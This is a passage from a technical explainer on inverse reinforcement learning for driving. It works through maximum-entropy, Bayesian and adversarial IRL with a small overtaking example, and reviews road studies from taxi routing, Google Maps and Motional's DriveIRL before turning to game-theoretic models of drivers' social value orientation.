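−ln P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(τ′)), summed over every available trajectory τ′

The weights of the reward function are therefore the multipliers on the feature constraints. The result has the same form as the earlier rule for noisy choices, with β set to 1 and whole trajectories as the options. Rawat and Rust show that it also matches the economists' multinomial logit model.

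To find the weights, the program makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a recorded trajectory is w·f̄ − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z with respect to the weights is the average of the features under the model's own probabilities, so

gradient = observed feature averages − expected feature averages

If drivers in the log went faster on average than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on speed. It then recalculates the model's predictions and repeats. It stops when the predicted averages match those in the log, which was the condition the derivation started from. The log-probability has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the program can't get stuck at one.

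The formula works when each action has a predictable result. When the result depends partly on luck, such as whether the driver behind eases off, the model treats people as though they could choose the lucky outcome. According to Rawat and Rust, this biases the model towards risk-taking. A 2010 version corrects this by counting only the randomness in the driver's own choices.

### Three options and a hundred logs

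Suppose 100 logs each show a driver behind a slow lorry who can stay there, pull out into a wide gap, or pull out into a tight one. The reward function scores each option as a·progress − b·closeness, where a and b are weights. The final column gives each option's score at the weights that best fit the logs.

| Option | Progress | Closeness | Times chosen | Score at best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
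| Stay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 1.40 |
| Wide gap | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 2.10 |
| Tight gap | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.30 |

Under the formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Drivers chose the wide gap twice as often as staying and six times as often as the tight gap, so

0.4a − 0.2b = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

−0.1a + 0.6b = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

The solution is a ≈ 3.52 and b ≈ 3.57. These weights reproduce the 30, 60 and 10 exactly, which is possible only because the example has two weights and two independent ratios. Real logs contain far more situations than weights, so a program has to adjust the weights step by step toward the best overall fit.

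The same example shows how those steps work. With both weights at zero, every option scores zero and has a probability of one third:

- Average progress is 0.79 in the logs and 0.80 in the model.
- Average closeness is 0.30 in the logs and 0.43 in the model.

The gradient for a is 0.79 − 0.80 = −0.01. Closeness has a minus sign in the reward, so the gradient for b is 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13. If the program adds the whole gradient to the weights, they become a = −0.01 and b = 0.13.

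The weight on progress, a, has moved in the wrong direction. The model predicted that a third of drivers would take the tight gap, the fastest option, but only a tenth did, so drivers seemed slightly less keen on progress than if they had chosen at random. As b grows, the model predicts fewer drivers in the tight gap and its average progress falls below 0.79, so the gradient for a is positive by the third step. The program needs several hundred steps of this size to get close to 3.52 and 3.57.

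Small changes to the inputs can produce quite different objectives from the same 100 choices:

- If the designer leaves out closeness, the best fit is a ≈ −0.21. The program concludes that drivers mildly dislike getting ahead.
- If a tracking error raises the closeness of the wide gap from 0.3 to 0.4 in every log, the fit becomes a ≈ 5.20 and b ≈ 4.62.
- If the program never generates the tight gap and drops the ten logs in which drivers took it, only the first equation remains. Weights of a = 1.73 and b = 0 then fit perfectly, so the logs no longer provide any evidence that drivers mind being close to other cars.

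The size of the weights also reflects how consistently people choose. Doubling both weights would leave the wide gap as the best option, but the model would predict that drivers choose the three options about 20, 78 and 2 times out of 100. A fitted weight of 3.52 therefore combines how much drivers care about progress with how reliably they act on it.

All 100 drivers in this example share one pair of weights. A University of Leeds project applied IRL to drone footage of a motorway, and CDRC's summary of it, *Can robots learn to drive like humans?*, reports that drivers' random behaviour was difficult to capture with a single reward function. Huang and colleagues fitted separate weights for each driver, which allows for different tastes but leaves much less data for each fit. They cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on camera into 50 segments of five seconds, so the segments must overlap heavily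 and contain far fewer than 50 independent choices. They also added a penalty on large weights to keep them from becoming extreme.

### Why the alternatives are expensive

Z had three terms in the example, but on a real road it has to include a term for every sequence of actions the driver could have taken. Even with only five possible actions every tenth of a second, there are 5⁵⁰ sequences over five seconds, or about 9 × 10³⁴. The program has to recalculate Z every time the weights change. *Diversity in Action* (2020) calls this calculation the most daunting part of maximum-entropy IRL when states and actions are continuous.

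The original method avoids listing trajectories by working backwards through the states, calculating how good each state is from the states that can follow it. This works on a small grid, but the number of states multiplies with every quantity the designer adds. Describing five cars by their speeds and their positions along and across the road takes 15 numbers. If each number can take ten values, there are 10¹⁵ states, and the program has to repeat the calculation every time the weights change.

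Sampling replaces the full sum with a sum over a manageable number of trajectories. Huang and colleagues use their 33 or fewer generated alternatives as the sample. They simulated each one once and stored its feature totals, so the 200 rounds of weight adjustment needed only simple arithmetic. Learning one driver's weights from 35 segments took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor. *Driving with Style* (2019) saved computation by reusing the options that a self-driving car's planning software already generates to choose the car's next action.

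The choice of sample affects the answer. Suppose the program in the three-option example generates two almost identical versions of the wide gap. The model now predicts that the wide gap will attract twice as many drivers at the same score, so a lower score is enough to explain the 60 who took it. The fit changes to a ≈ 1.0 and b ≈ 2.0, and closeness appears to matter twice as much as progress. A program can correct for this by dividing each sample's term in the sum by how likely the sampler was to produce it, which here would halve the contribution of each copy. Rawat and Rust describe guided cost learning, a 2016 method that combines this correction with a neural-network reward.

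The sample also determines which decisions the reward must account for. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020), every sampled trajectory has the same start and goal as the recorded one, so the weights describe how the driver reached the goal but not why they chose it. Huang and colleagues fixed only the start, so their weights must also account for the choice of lane.

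A short planning horizon reduces the number of alternatives further. With five actions and five decisions, there are only 3,125 sequences. But the program can't account for reasons that lie beyond the horizon. If a driver moves to the slow lane because their exit is a kilometre away, a five-second trajectory shows only that they gave up speed.

The Laplace approximation avoids sampling by assuming that the recorded trajectory is better than any small variation on it. The program then only has to compute how quickly the reward falls off around that trajectory. *Diversity in Action* uses this method. Huang and colleagues object that real driving may not be even locally optimal. The approximation also ignores very different options, such as staying behind a lorry that the driver overtook.

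Recent methods try to avoid repeated planning altogether. They first learn the total value Q(s, a) of taking an action in a state, including everything that follows, and then subtract the value of the future to find the immediate reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

Computing rewards from values takes one subtraction and avoids the full planning problem that must be solved to compute values from rewards. Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method that uses neural networks to learn both terms of that subtraction from recorded transitions, without a separate model of how the world responds to actions. However, it requires the reward for one action in each state to be known in advance.

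### Bayesian IRL returns a range of objectives

Maximum-entropy IRL normally returns a single set of weights, with no indication of how far to trust them. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before the program sees any data. It then updates this using the probability that a driver with that reward would have produced the log:

P(reward | log) ∝ P(log | reward) × P(reward)

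The result, called the posterior, is a probability for every candidate reward. In the three-option example with a nearly flat prior, a would be about 3.5 and b about 3.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The logs therefore show clearly that drivers care about both progress and closeness, but give little evidence about which has the larger weight. With only ten logs in the same proportions, the standard deviations would be roughly three times as large.

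A car can use the posterior to act cautiously or to decide what to ask, as in the earlier lorry examples. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present Bayesian IRL as a way to put Russell's three principles into practice.

A program can update the posterior over a driver's reward as new trajectory data arrive. *SocialTraj* (2025) does this and describes each driver's reward with a single angle, which expresses how much weight the driver gives to other people's outcomes. Estimating only one unknown takes relatively little computation.

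The main obstacle for Bayesian IRL has been scaling to larger problems, because the original 2007 method solves a planning problem for each of the many reward functions it tries. Bajgar and colleagues note that applications of IRL to real-world settings, including driving, have generally settled for a single estimate of the reward. Their own method learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. They tested it on small grids, a simulated motorway and other games, and report that it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from raw pixels. The method relies on several approximations and works best with extra data from outside the expert's usual path. Its uncertainty estimates matter most in situations off that path, which a log of competent driving seldom includes.

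A neutral prior is hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a prior that treats all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely still favours some behaviour over others. The three-option example has the same problem. If every direction of the pair (a, b) is equally likely, including negative weights, the tight gap is the best option 44% of the time, staying 41%, and the wide gap 15%. Requiring both weights to be positive raises the wide gap's share to 60%. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many logs, but it may largely determine the computed reward when the only data is a few seconds of one driver's behaviour.

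### Adversarial IRL learns by trying to tell copies from originals

Adversarial methods avoid calculating Z by training two programs against each other. The policy produces driving, and the discriminator estimates whether each piece of driving came from the log or from the policy. The policy scores well when the discriminator rates its driving as likely to have come from the log.

Suppose the policy in the three-option example starts by choosing at random. The wide gap makes up 60% of the log but only 33% of the policy's choices, so the best possible discriminator gives a wide-gap choice a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.33) ≈ 0.64 of having come from the log. The probability is 0.47 for staying and 0.23 for the tight gap. The policy learns to take the wide gap more often and the tight gap less often. Once it chooses the options in the recorded proportions, the discriminator can't distinguish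 its choices from those in the log and gives every option a probability of 0.5.

This is the idea behind generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016. GAIL produces a policy but no lasting objective, because the discriminator's scores are all the same once the policy has succeeded. Rawat and Rust add that the scores depend on how the training environment behaves, so they are unreliable in other environments.

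Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), published in 2018, changes the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it. The discriminator gives each move from state s to state s′ the score

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

AIRL then calculates the probability that the action came from the log as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking that action. The term g is meant to capture the reward, and h is meant to capture how promising a state is for the future. Along a trajectory, the h terms for the intermediate states cancel out, so h doesn't affect which course of action is best. After training, AIRL returns g as the reward, together with the policy.

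In the three-option example, f settles at the logarithm of each option's share, which is −1.20 for staying, −0.51 for the wide gap and −2.30 for the tight gap. So f is 0.69 higher for the wide gap than for staying, and 1.79 higher than for the tight gap, the same differences as in the two equations for a and b. AIRL therefore recovers the same preferences from the log without computing Z. But unless the designer builds g from progress and closeness, AIRL gives only a score for each option and doesn't show why drivers prefer one to another.

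Separating g from h can make the reward usable in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained with GAIL failed completely, while one retrained with AIRL's reward learned a new way to crawl.

The mathematical guarantee for this separation holds only when actions have fixed results and the reward depends on the state alone. Traffic doesn't meet the first condition, because other drivers are unpredictable. It meets the second only if the designer includes quantities such as acceleration in the state, since passengers care about how hard the car brakes as well as where it ends up. Rawat and Rust report that a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction avoided these limits by using the readers' option to stop, which could be assumed to be worth zero. Drivers in moving traffic have no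 such option, so a designer would have to find another action whose value is already known.

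## How well have objectives learned from logs worked on real roads?

Researchers have tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on real road data since 2008, with stronger results for choosing routes than for controlling the car. They nearly always evaluate a learned objective by how closely the behaviour it produces matches what people did. This is usually the best evidence available because researchers can't observe a driver's true objective, but quite different objectives can match the behaviour equally well.

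### Pittsburgh taxi drivers, 2008

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The taxis' GPS recorders logged more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Software matched the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of trips that were too short, circular or noisy, fitted the reward to a fifth of the rest, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

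The researchers described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for these counts across all 25 drivers. Given only the start and end of a test trip, the program predicted a route that shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one on 53% of trips. Predicting the fastest route achieved this on 43% of trips, and the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method on 51%.

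That competing method assumes a driver chooses at each junction based on the best route beyond it. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination. One leaves at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. The competing method gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, only because of where they branch. The maximum-entropy method compares whole routes and gives each a third.

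A companion paper by the same group, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate weight for every road segment, and used 80% of the trips for training. The share of routes that matched rose to 61%, compared with 44% for the fastest route. A program that copied the turns taxis had most often taken at each junction, on trips to similar destinations, matched only 30%. That program has little data to use where few taxis have made a similar trip, whereas a learned preference for avoiding narrow roads applies anywhere on the map. This is good evidence that objectives transfer better than copied actions, at least for routes.

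The companion paper also tested whether the program could infer a taxi's destination from the part of the route already driven. A destination is a goal in the everyday sense, and the log records it, so the program's estimates can be checked. After a fifth of the trip, the estimate was off by 5.8 kilometres on average, compared with 7.3 for the best earlier method. After nine-tenths, it was still off by 3.3 kilometres. Taxi drivers visit an unusually wide range of places, which makes the task harder, but a program can clearly predict a driver's turns well and still estimate the destination only roughly.

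Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes to ordinary drivers, but found it hard to assess how good a recommendation was, so they measured how well their method predicted drivers' routes instead. Most later studies have also measured prediction.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Google applied the idea to a road network with 200 million states. It used the 110 million trips mentioned earlier for training and another 10 million for testing. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues report in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024) that route quality improved by 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds.

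"Route quality" here means the share of test trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, it rose about 7 percentage points, from 42.8% under Google's hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%. Exact match is a strict test, since a route that differs by one side street counts as a failure. On a more lenient measure, the overlap between the road segments in the two routes, the score rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. The 24% figure for two-wheelers comes from a smaller set of test cities, because Google had no worldwide two-wheeler data.

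#### Planning carefully nearby and roughly far away

Maximum-entropy IRL is very slow on a large map because it has to account for every route to the destination. An older method is fast because it uses only the best route, but it works badly for travellers who don't always take that route.

Receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP), the algorithm that Barnes and colleagues developed, combines the two. It starts by finding the reward of the best route from every point s to the destination, and calls this v₀(s). It then works through a chosen number of steps H, at each step computing

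vₕ(s) = ln Σ exp(r(s, a) + vₕ₋₁(s′)), summed over every turn a available at s

where r is the reward for taking the turn and s′ is the road it leads to. Within H steps of the recorded route, the traveller can choose among all the turns, with better ones more likely. Beyond that, the algorithm assumes that the traveller simply follows the best route.

In the taxi example, a traveller with a horizon of H = 1 sees two equally good turns at the first junction, so the route that leaves there has a 50% probability. With H = 2, the traveller also takes the later split into account, and each route has a probability of one third. An unlimited horizon gives maximum-entropy IRL, and H = 0 gives the older best-route method.

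RHIP's clear benefit is speed. In the tests, its most accurate setting, H = 10, trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan the way RHIP does, considering nearby options in detail and approximating the rest, but the accuracy figures give that idea little support. With the largest reward model, RHIP matched 50.3% of driving routes in nine test cities and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1%. The p-value was 0.051 for that difference and 0.122 for RHIP's corresponding lead on two-wheelers.

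#### How much came from the large model

The size of the reward model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. The table shows the share of routes matched exactly in the test cities. Every row but the first uses RHIP.

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
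| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network and adjustments together | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The neural network alone produced slightly less than half of the total gain. The rest required the 360 million adjustments, each applying to one piece of road.

Many of the largest adjustments corrected errors in the map. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that Google had marked as private because it has a large gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly go through, so the program raised the reward for that segment and stopped sending people on a long detour. In Spokane, it lowered the reward for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both corrections help travellers, but they reflect which roads are usable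 rather than what drivers prefer. An adjustment for one street also can't transfer to a street that nobody has driven.

Even the general part of the reward was less accurate when Barnes and colleagues learned it in one region and tested it in another. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences. It could also mean that the same features describe different things in different places, since an unpaved road in Orlando may not resemble one in Cairo.

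Google recorded the trips while people were using its navigation, so some travellers were presumably following the existing system's advice rather than choosing freely. This would raise the baseline's score and could also teach the new system to repeat old recommendations. Barnes and colleagues accept that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. Barnes also mentions "intuitive wins" in live experiments with Google Maps users, but gives no figures for whether people preferred the new routes.

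For Google, an objective has a practical advantage over a policy, whether or not it captures what people want. A reward needs only one value for each road segment, which Google can compute in advance and use in an ordinary route-search program, whereas a policy must specify which way to turn at every junction for every destination.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Controlling a car is harder than choosing its route, because the car has to make decisions several times a second in moving traffic. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveIRL, a system from the self-driving car company Motional, as the first planner trained by IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic.

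#### The generator, the filter and the scorer

A hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the planned route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. All of them lead the car back towards the middle of its lane.

A safety filter, also hand-written, then removes the dangerous proposals. It simulates every other vehicle braking hard, at 3.5 metres per second squared, while the car follows the proposed trajectory for one second and then brakes more gently, at 2.5. If the gap ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the proposal. A car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed can therefore hold its speed only with a gap of at least about 21 metres, or roughly two seconds. Engineers thus set by hand a minimum for following distance, one of the trade-offs that Abbeel and Ng could not confidently weight.

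A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining proposals. Its inputs include the time before a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerk, and how closely the car keeps to the speed limit. Maximum-entropy IRL trains the network to give high scores to trajectories like those a human driver chose.

The training data came from about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, cut into 11-second scenes. A skilled driver drove the company's own vehicle, which makes the recordings closer to demonstrations than to everyday records. Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed every scene in which the car changed lanes, because they mainly wanted the network to learn how to follow traffic. As a result, it learned nothing about when human drivers consider overtaking worthwhile.

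#### Results in replay and on the road

The main test was log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If the car drives more slowly than the human did, the vehicle behind may hit it, so replay can make a planner look more dangerous than it is.

Phan-Minh and colleagues replayed 3,000 scenes and compared DriveIRL with a standard car-following formula. DriveIRL stayed much closer to the human's path, with an average error of 2.2 against 4.5 for the formula (in metres, with a penalty for pointing in a different direction). It collided in 0.1% of scenes (about 3) with the safety filter and 0.3% (about 9) without it, while the formula collided in 0.5% (about 15). Chance could explain the difference between DriveIRL without the filter and the formula. The formula gave a more comfortable ride. The test shows that the learned objective made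 the car drive more like a person, but not that learning the objective made it safer.

On the Strip, the car drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route autonomously without the safety filter. The human operator took over where the test rules required it, and twice more because the car behaved badly. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. The difference could be due to chance, because at the earlier rate of two bad moments in 8.8 miles, about a fifth of 6.9-mile runs would have none. Less than 16 miles of autonomous driving can show that the system works on a busy street, but is too little to estimate how often it would crash.

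### One driver's own style

Both the taxi study and Google Maps pooled many people's trips, although people's tastes differ a good deal. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no more than eight ever chose the same route. Eight liked exploring unfamiliar areas and nine disliked it. A single reward for the whole group would describe few of these students well. Eleven liked driving above the speed limit, which a designer may not want a car to learn.

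Learning a separate objective for each driver or driving style leaves little data for each one. Abbeel and Ng used two minutes of simulated driving per style, and Huang and colleagues used about a minute per driver, all recorded between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning. In a minute of rush-hour traffic, someone who is late for work may drive exactly like someone who is always impatient.

One solution is to learn most of the driving from general data and only the differences from the individual. *NDST* (2024) does this by imitation. It trains a general driving model, freezes it, and then trains a small extra block for each driver that converts the general model's actions into that driver's. However, the block doesn't explain why the driver differs from the general model.

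IRL has not done especially well at learning personal driving style. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compares five methods by how closely the resulting driving resembles the individual's. IRL came last with a score of 0.659, behaviour cloning scored 0.681, and the paper's own method scored 0.706. The score measures only resemblance, which is what cloning aims for, so it doesn't show which method would work better on an unfamiliar road.

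The learned styles were also only slightly distinct. On one of two test routes, the models of different drivers had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.641 to the unpersonalised model. On the other route, the figures were 0.672 and 0.689. In a separate study, 50 people consistently preferred the personalised driving to the general model's. They evidently noticed a difference and liked it, but they could have done so even if the program had not recovered anyone's objective. People may want a car to drive more timidly than they do, so a perfect copy of their own style might have pleased them less.

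### What planners use now

IRL is no longer the obvious choice for a new planner. According to Rahmani and colleagues, traffic simulations now commonly rely on imitation learning, reinforcement learning and world models, and self-driving cars on public roads increasingly use them too. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop. Reinforcement learning includes self-play, which some researchers combine with human data.

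Imitation avoids the repeated planning that makes IRL slow, but its errors accumulate. Suppose a program makes five decisions a second, and each has a 0.1% chance of putting the car in an unfamiliar situation, after which all its decisions are bad. Over 10 seconds, or 50 decisions, an error at the first decision makes all 50 bad, an error at the second makes 49 bad, and so on. The expected number of bad decisions is about 0.001 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) ≈ 1.3. Over 20 seconds it is about 5, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the number of bad decisions. DriveIRL limits this problem because every trajectory it proposes leads back towards the middle of the lane.

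IRL and imitation are also harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Barnes and colleagues point out that learning a reward for routes is equivalent to a classification problem in which every possible route is a category. A road map has too many routes to list, but DriveIRL has at most about 150 proposals, so its maximum-entropy calculation amounts to training a classifier to pick the proposal closest to what the human did. The learned scoring function counts as an objective only to the extent that its scores remain sensible in situations unlike those in the log.

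Preference learning can also start from recorded scenes. People compare several ways a scene could have continued, including some that no recorded driver chose, such as squeezing past a cyclist. In the comparison of personal styles in *Driving Like Yourself*, preference learning scored 0.680, above IRL and almost level with cloning. This is a respectable result given that the test measured resemblance, which is not the main purpose of preference learning.

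*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes a 2025 method that refines an automated car's safety constraints using the moments when the user takes control. Besides recording what the driver did, as an ordinary log does, a takeover shows that the driver objected to what the car was doing. The review also cites a 2023 planner that uses IRL to infer personalised costs as the car drives, so IRL is still used as one component of larger systems.

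### What logs seldom contain

The events that matter most for safety are rare, so even a long log may contain none of them. A 556-hour log like DriveIRL's has about a 5% chance of including an event that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving. An event's absence from the log also proves little, because an event that happens as often as once every 186 hours still has a 5% chance of never appearing.

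The road tests in Las Vegas reflected this. The operator had to take over in construction zones, at bus stops and for emergency vehicles, which Phan-Minh and colleagues had not designed the system to handle.

Route logs have a similar weakness. In Syracuse, Google's program learned to send drivers along a segment that is occasionally closed, because the detour is long and most trips get through. A fixed reward for that segment works on most days but will be wrong when the road is closed.

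Designers can give more weight to the unusual scenes they have. During training, DriveIRL multiplies each scene's contribution by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the model already gives to the human's choice. A scene with P = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its influence, while one with P = 0.1 keeps 81%. This directs learning towards scenes that the model gets wrong, but it can't add scenes that are missing from the logs.

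Another approach is to train on invented situations. Phan-Minh and colleagues randomly shifted the car's starting position (typically by about a metre), direction and speed in the training scenes so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. In replay, the share of scenes with tailgating fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. Roughly doubling the shifts made the results slightly worse. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes researchers who add synthetic scenes from simulators. A simulator can produce a child running into the road as often as the designer likes, but it can't show what a real driver would have done, so somebody has to decide the right response.

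When a driving log contains no crashes, no finite penalty for crashing fits best in maximum-entropy IRL. The observed average for collisions is zero, but the model's expected average is always slightly above zero because the model gives every available trajectory some probability, including those that end in a crash. The program tries to make the two averages equal, so it increases the penalty at every step. The log shows that drivers avoid crashing, but not how much delay or discomfort they would accept to reduce a small risk of a crash. Huang and colleagues set their collision weight by hand, and DriveIRL relies on a hand-written filter for its basic guarantee against collisions.

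## How can a machine infer what other road users want and how much they care about others?

Most of the methods described so far infer one driver's objective at a time. They treat the surrounding cars as moving obstacles or give them all the same fixed rule for reacting. But in dense traffic, drivers' actions depend on what they expect others to do, and people often give way to strangers even though it delays them. To explain such behaviour, a model has to represent several people's decisions together and allow that they may care about one another.

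### When the best choice depends on someone else

In the lorry example, pulling out would gain the driver 5 metres per second. Suppose the closeness to the car in the next lane will be 0.8 if that car keeps its speed, but only 0.3 if its driver eases off. The first driver pulls out because they expect the other to ease off. A program that assumes the other car will keep its speed infers a closeness weight below 5/0.8 = 6.25 (with the speed weight at 1), which suggests a rather careless driver. A program that accounted for the driver's expectation would infer only that the weight is below 5/0.3 ≈ 16.7, so the driver may be quite cautious and have correctly predicted what the other would do.

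A rule for how nearby cars react, like the braking formula in Huang and colleagues' simulation, reduces this error but doesn't depend on what each driver wants. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) describe the deeper problem that every driver is adapting to the others, so the best choice for one changes whenever another changes approach.

Game theory deals with this by giving each driver a reward and solving for all their choices together. The table shows invented scores for a driver on a motorway and a driver joining from a slip road, with the motorway driver's score first in each pair.

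| | Joining driver goes | Joining driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driver keeps speed | −50, −50 | 10, 2 |
| Motorway driver yields | 8, 7 | 7, 1 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. Even if both drivers care only about themselves, this game has two equilibria. In one, the motorway driver keeps speed and the joining driver waits. In the other, the joining driver goes and the motorway driver yields, because keeping speed would cause a crash. The same two people could end up with either outcome, depending on what each expects the other to do.

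The outcome is easier to predict if one driver clearly chooses first. If the motorway driver chooses first, they can keep their speed and make the joining driver wait, which gives (10, 2), or yield and let the joining driver go, which gives (8, 7). A selfish motorway driver keeps their speed. If the joining driver chooses first and commits to going, even a selfish motorway driver yields.

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) note that the order of arrival can settle who leads at a four-way stop. In much of traffic nobody clearly leads, so they look for an equilibrium in which each driver's plan is the best response to the other's. A program can find one by improving each plan in turn until neither changes, but this may take too long for a moving car. They instead combine the conditions for every driver's best plan into a single optimisation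 problem. The solution is only locally best, so in a game like the one above it could be either equilibrium.

### An angle for how much a driver cares

Social value orientation (SVO), a measure from social psychology, describes how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Schwarting and colleagues write it as an angle φ in the driver's utility, the quantity the driver tries to maximise:

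utility = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other's outcome

A driver with an angle of 0° cares only about their own outcome. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weighs both outcomes equally, and one at 90° cares only about the other person's. A negative angle means the driver wants the other person to do badly. Competitive people, who try to maximise their lead over others, have an angle of about −45°. Psychologists can estimate a person's angle from how they choose to split rewards with someone else. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies that class about half of people as prosocial and about 40% as selfish, so a model that treats every driver as selfish is wrong about at least half of them.

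Suppose the motorway driver in the table chooses first. Yielding is the better option for this driver if

8 cos φ + 7 sin φ > 10 cos φ + 2 sin φ

This simplifies to 5 sin φ > 2 cos φ, or tan φ > 0.4, so the driver yields only if φ is above about 21.8°. The 2 is what the driver loses by yielding, and the 5 is what the other person gains. If the driver lost only 1, tan φ would have to exceed 0.2, and the threshold would fall to about 11.3°.

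### What one yield reveals

If the driver always takes the better option and the scores are right, one yield shows that the angle is above 21.8°. This rules out selfish and competitive drivers but doesn't distinguish someone at 25° from someone at 80°. A refusal to yield sets an upper limit in the same way. A driver who yields when it lowers their own score by 1, but keeps speed when yielding would lower it by 2, must have an angle between 11.3° and 21.8°. A program therefore learns more from varied encounters than from repeats of the same one.

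Real drivers choose less reliably. Under the earlier rule for noisy choices, with β at 1, a selfish driver would yield about 12% of the time in this example and a prosocial one about 89%. Suppose a program initially assumes that prosocial drivers outnumber selfish ones by five to four, and ignores every other type. After one yield, it would calculate a 90% chance that the driver is prosocial. Learning this much from one event depends on three assumptions about the encounter.

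The program needs an accurate figure for how much the driver lost by yielding. A driver at 15° would yield if the loss were 1, but a program that set the loss at 2 would wrongly infer an angle above 21.8°. The driver must also have had a real choice. If the joining driver had already committed to going, a selfish driver would yield as readily as an altruistic one, so the yield would not show which kind of driver it was.

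The angle also depends on how the program scales one person's outcomes against another's. Doubling all the joining driver's scores would lower the threshold from 21.8° to 11.3° without changing what either driver does. In a laboratory, experimenters can pay both people in the same money. One driver's delay and another's fright have no common unit, so an angle estimated from traffic means little without the reward functions used to compute it.

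### Ninety-two merges in Los Angeles

Schwarting and colleagues tested SVO on NGSIM data from a Los Angeles motorway, using 92 merges from a slip road into congested traffic. They first learned the drivers' reward functions from the data with maximum-entropy IRL. Then, for each candidate SVO angle, their program solved the game and predicted where the cars would go. It assigned higher probabilities to angles whose predictions were closer to the driver's actual path, and updated these probabilities as the merge went on.

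The table shows the error in predicted positions, relative to a baseline in which each driver plans alone and assumes the others will stay in their lanes.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver plans alone | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.82 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.75 |

The 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report comes from the last row. It is a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in metres fell by only about 13%. The game alone contributed little, and most of the improvement came from letting drivers care about each other to different degrees. Some of it may have come simply from having another number to adjust, since an angle that changes from moment to moment can also compensate for mistakes in the reward functions.

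Merging drivers were significantly more likely to be competitive than the drivers they merged among (P < 0.002). Taken literally, a competitive angle means that a driver is willing to give something up to make another driver worse off. A simpler explanation is that merging drivers were running out of slip road. If the learned reward understates how urgently they need to merge, the program can fit their pushing only by assigning them a competitive angle.

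The estimates are useful only while the drivers are affecting each other, because a driver on an empty road provides no evidence of how they treat other people. In one of Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, an automated car estimated the angle of a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate was poor while the cars were apart, quickly approached 80° as they negotiated the merge, and drifted away afterwards.

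### Courtesy as harm avoided

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measure consideration differently. Instead of counting everything that happens to the other driver, they count only the inconvenience that a car causes:

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost now − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The car minimises its own cost plus a weight, λ, times how much worse off it leaves the other driver than in the alternative. Leaving that driver better off does not reduce the total. Sun and colleagues justify this asymmetry with research showing that people mind losses more than they value equal gains.

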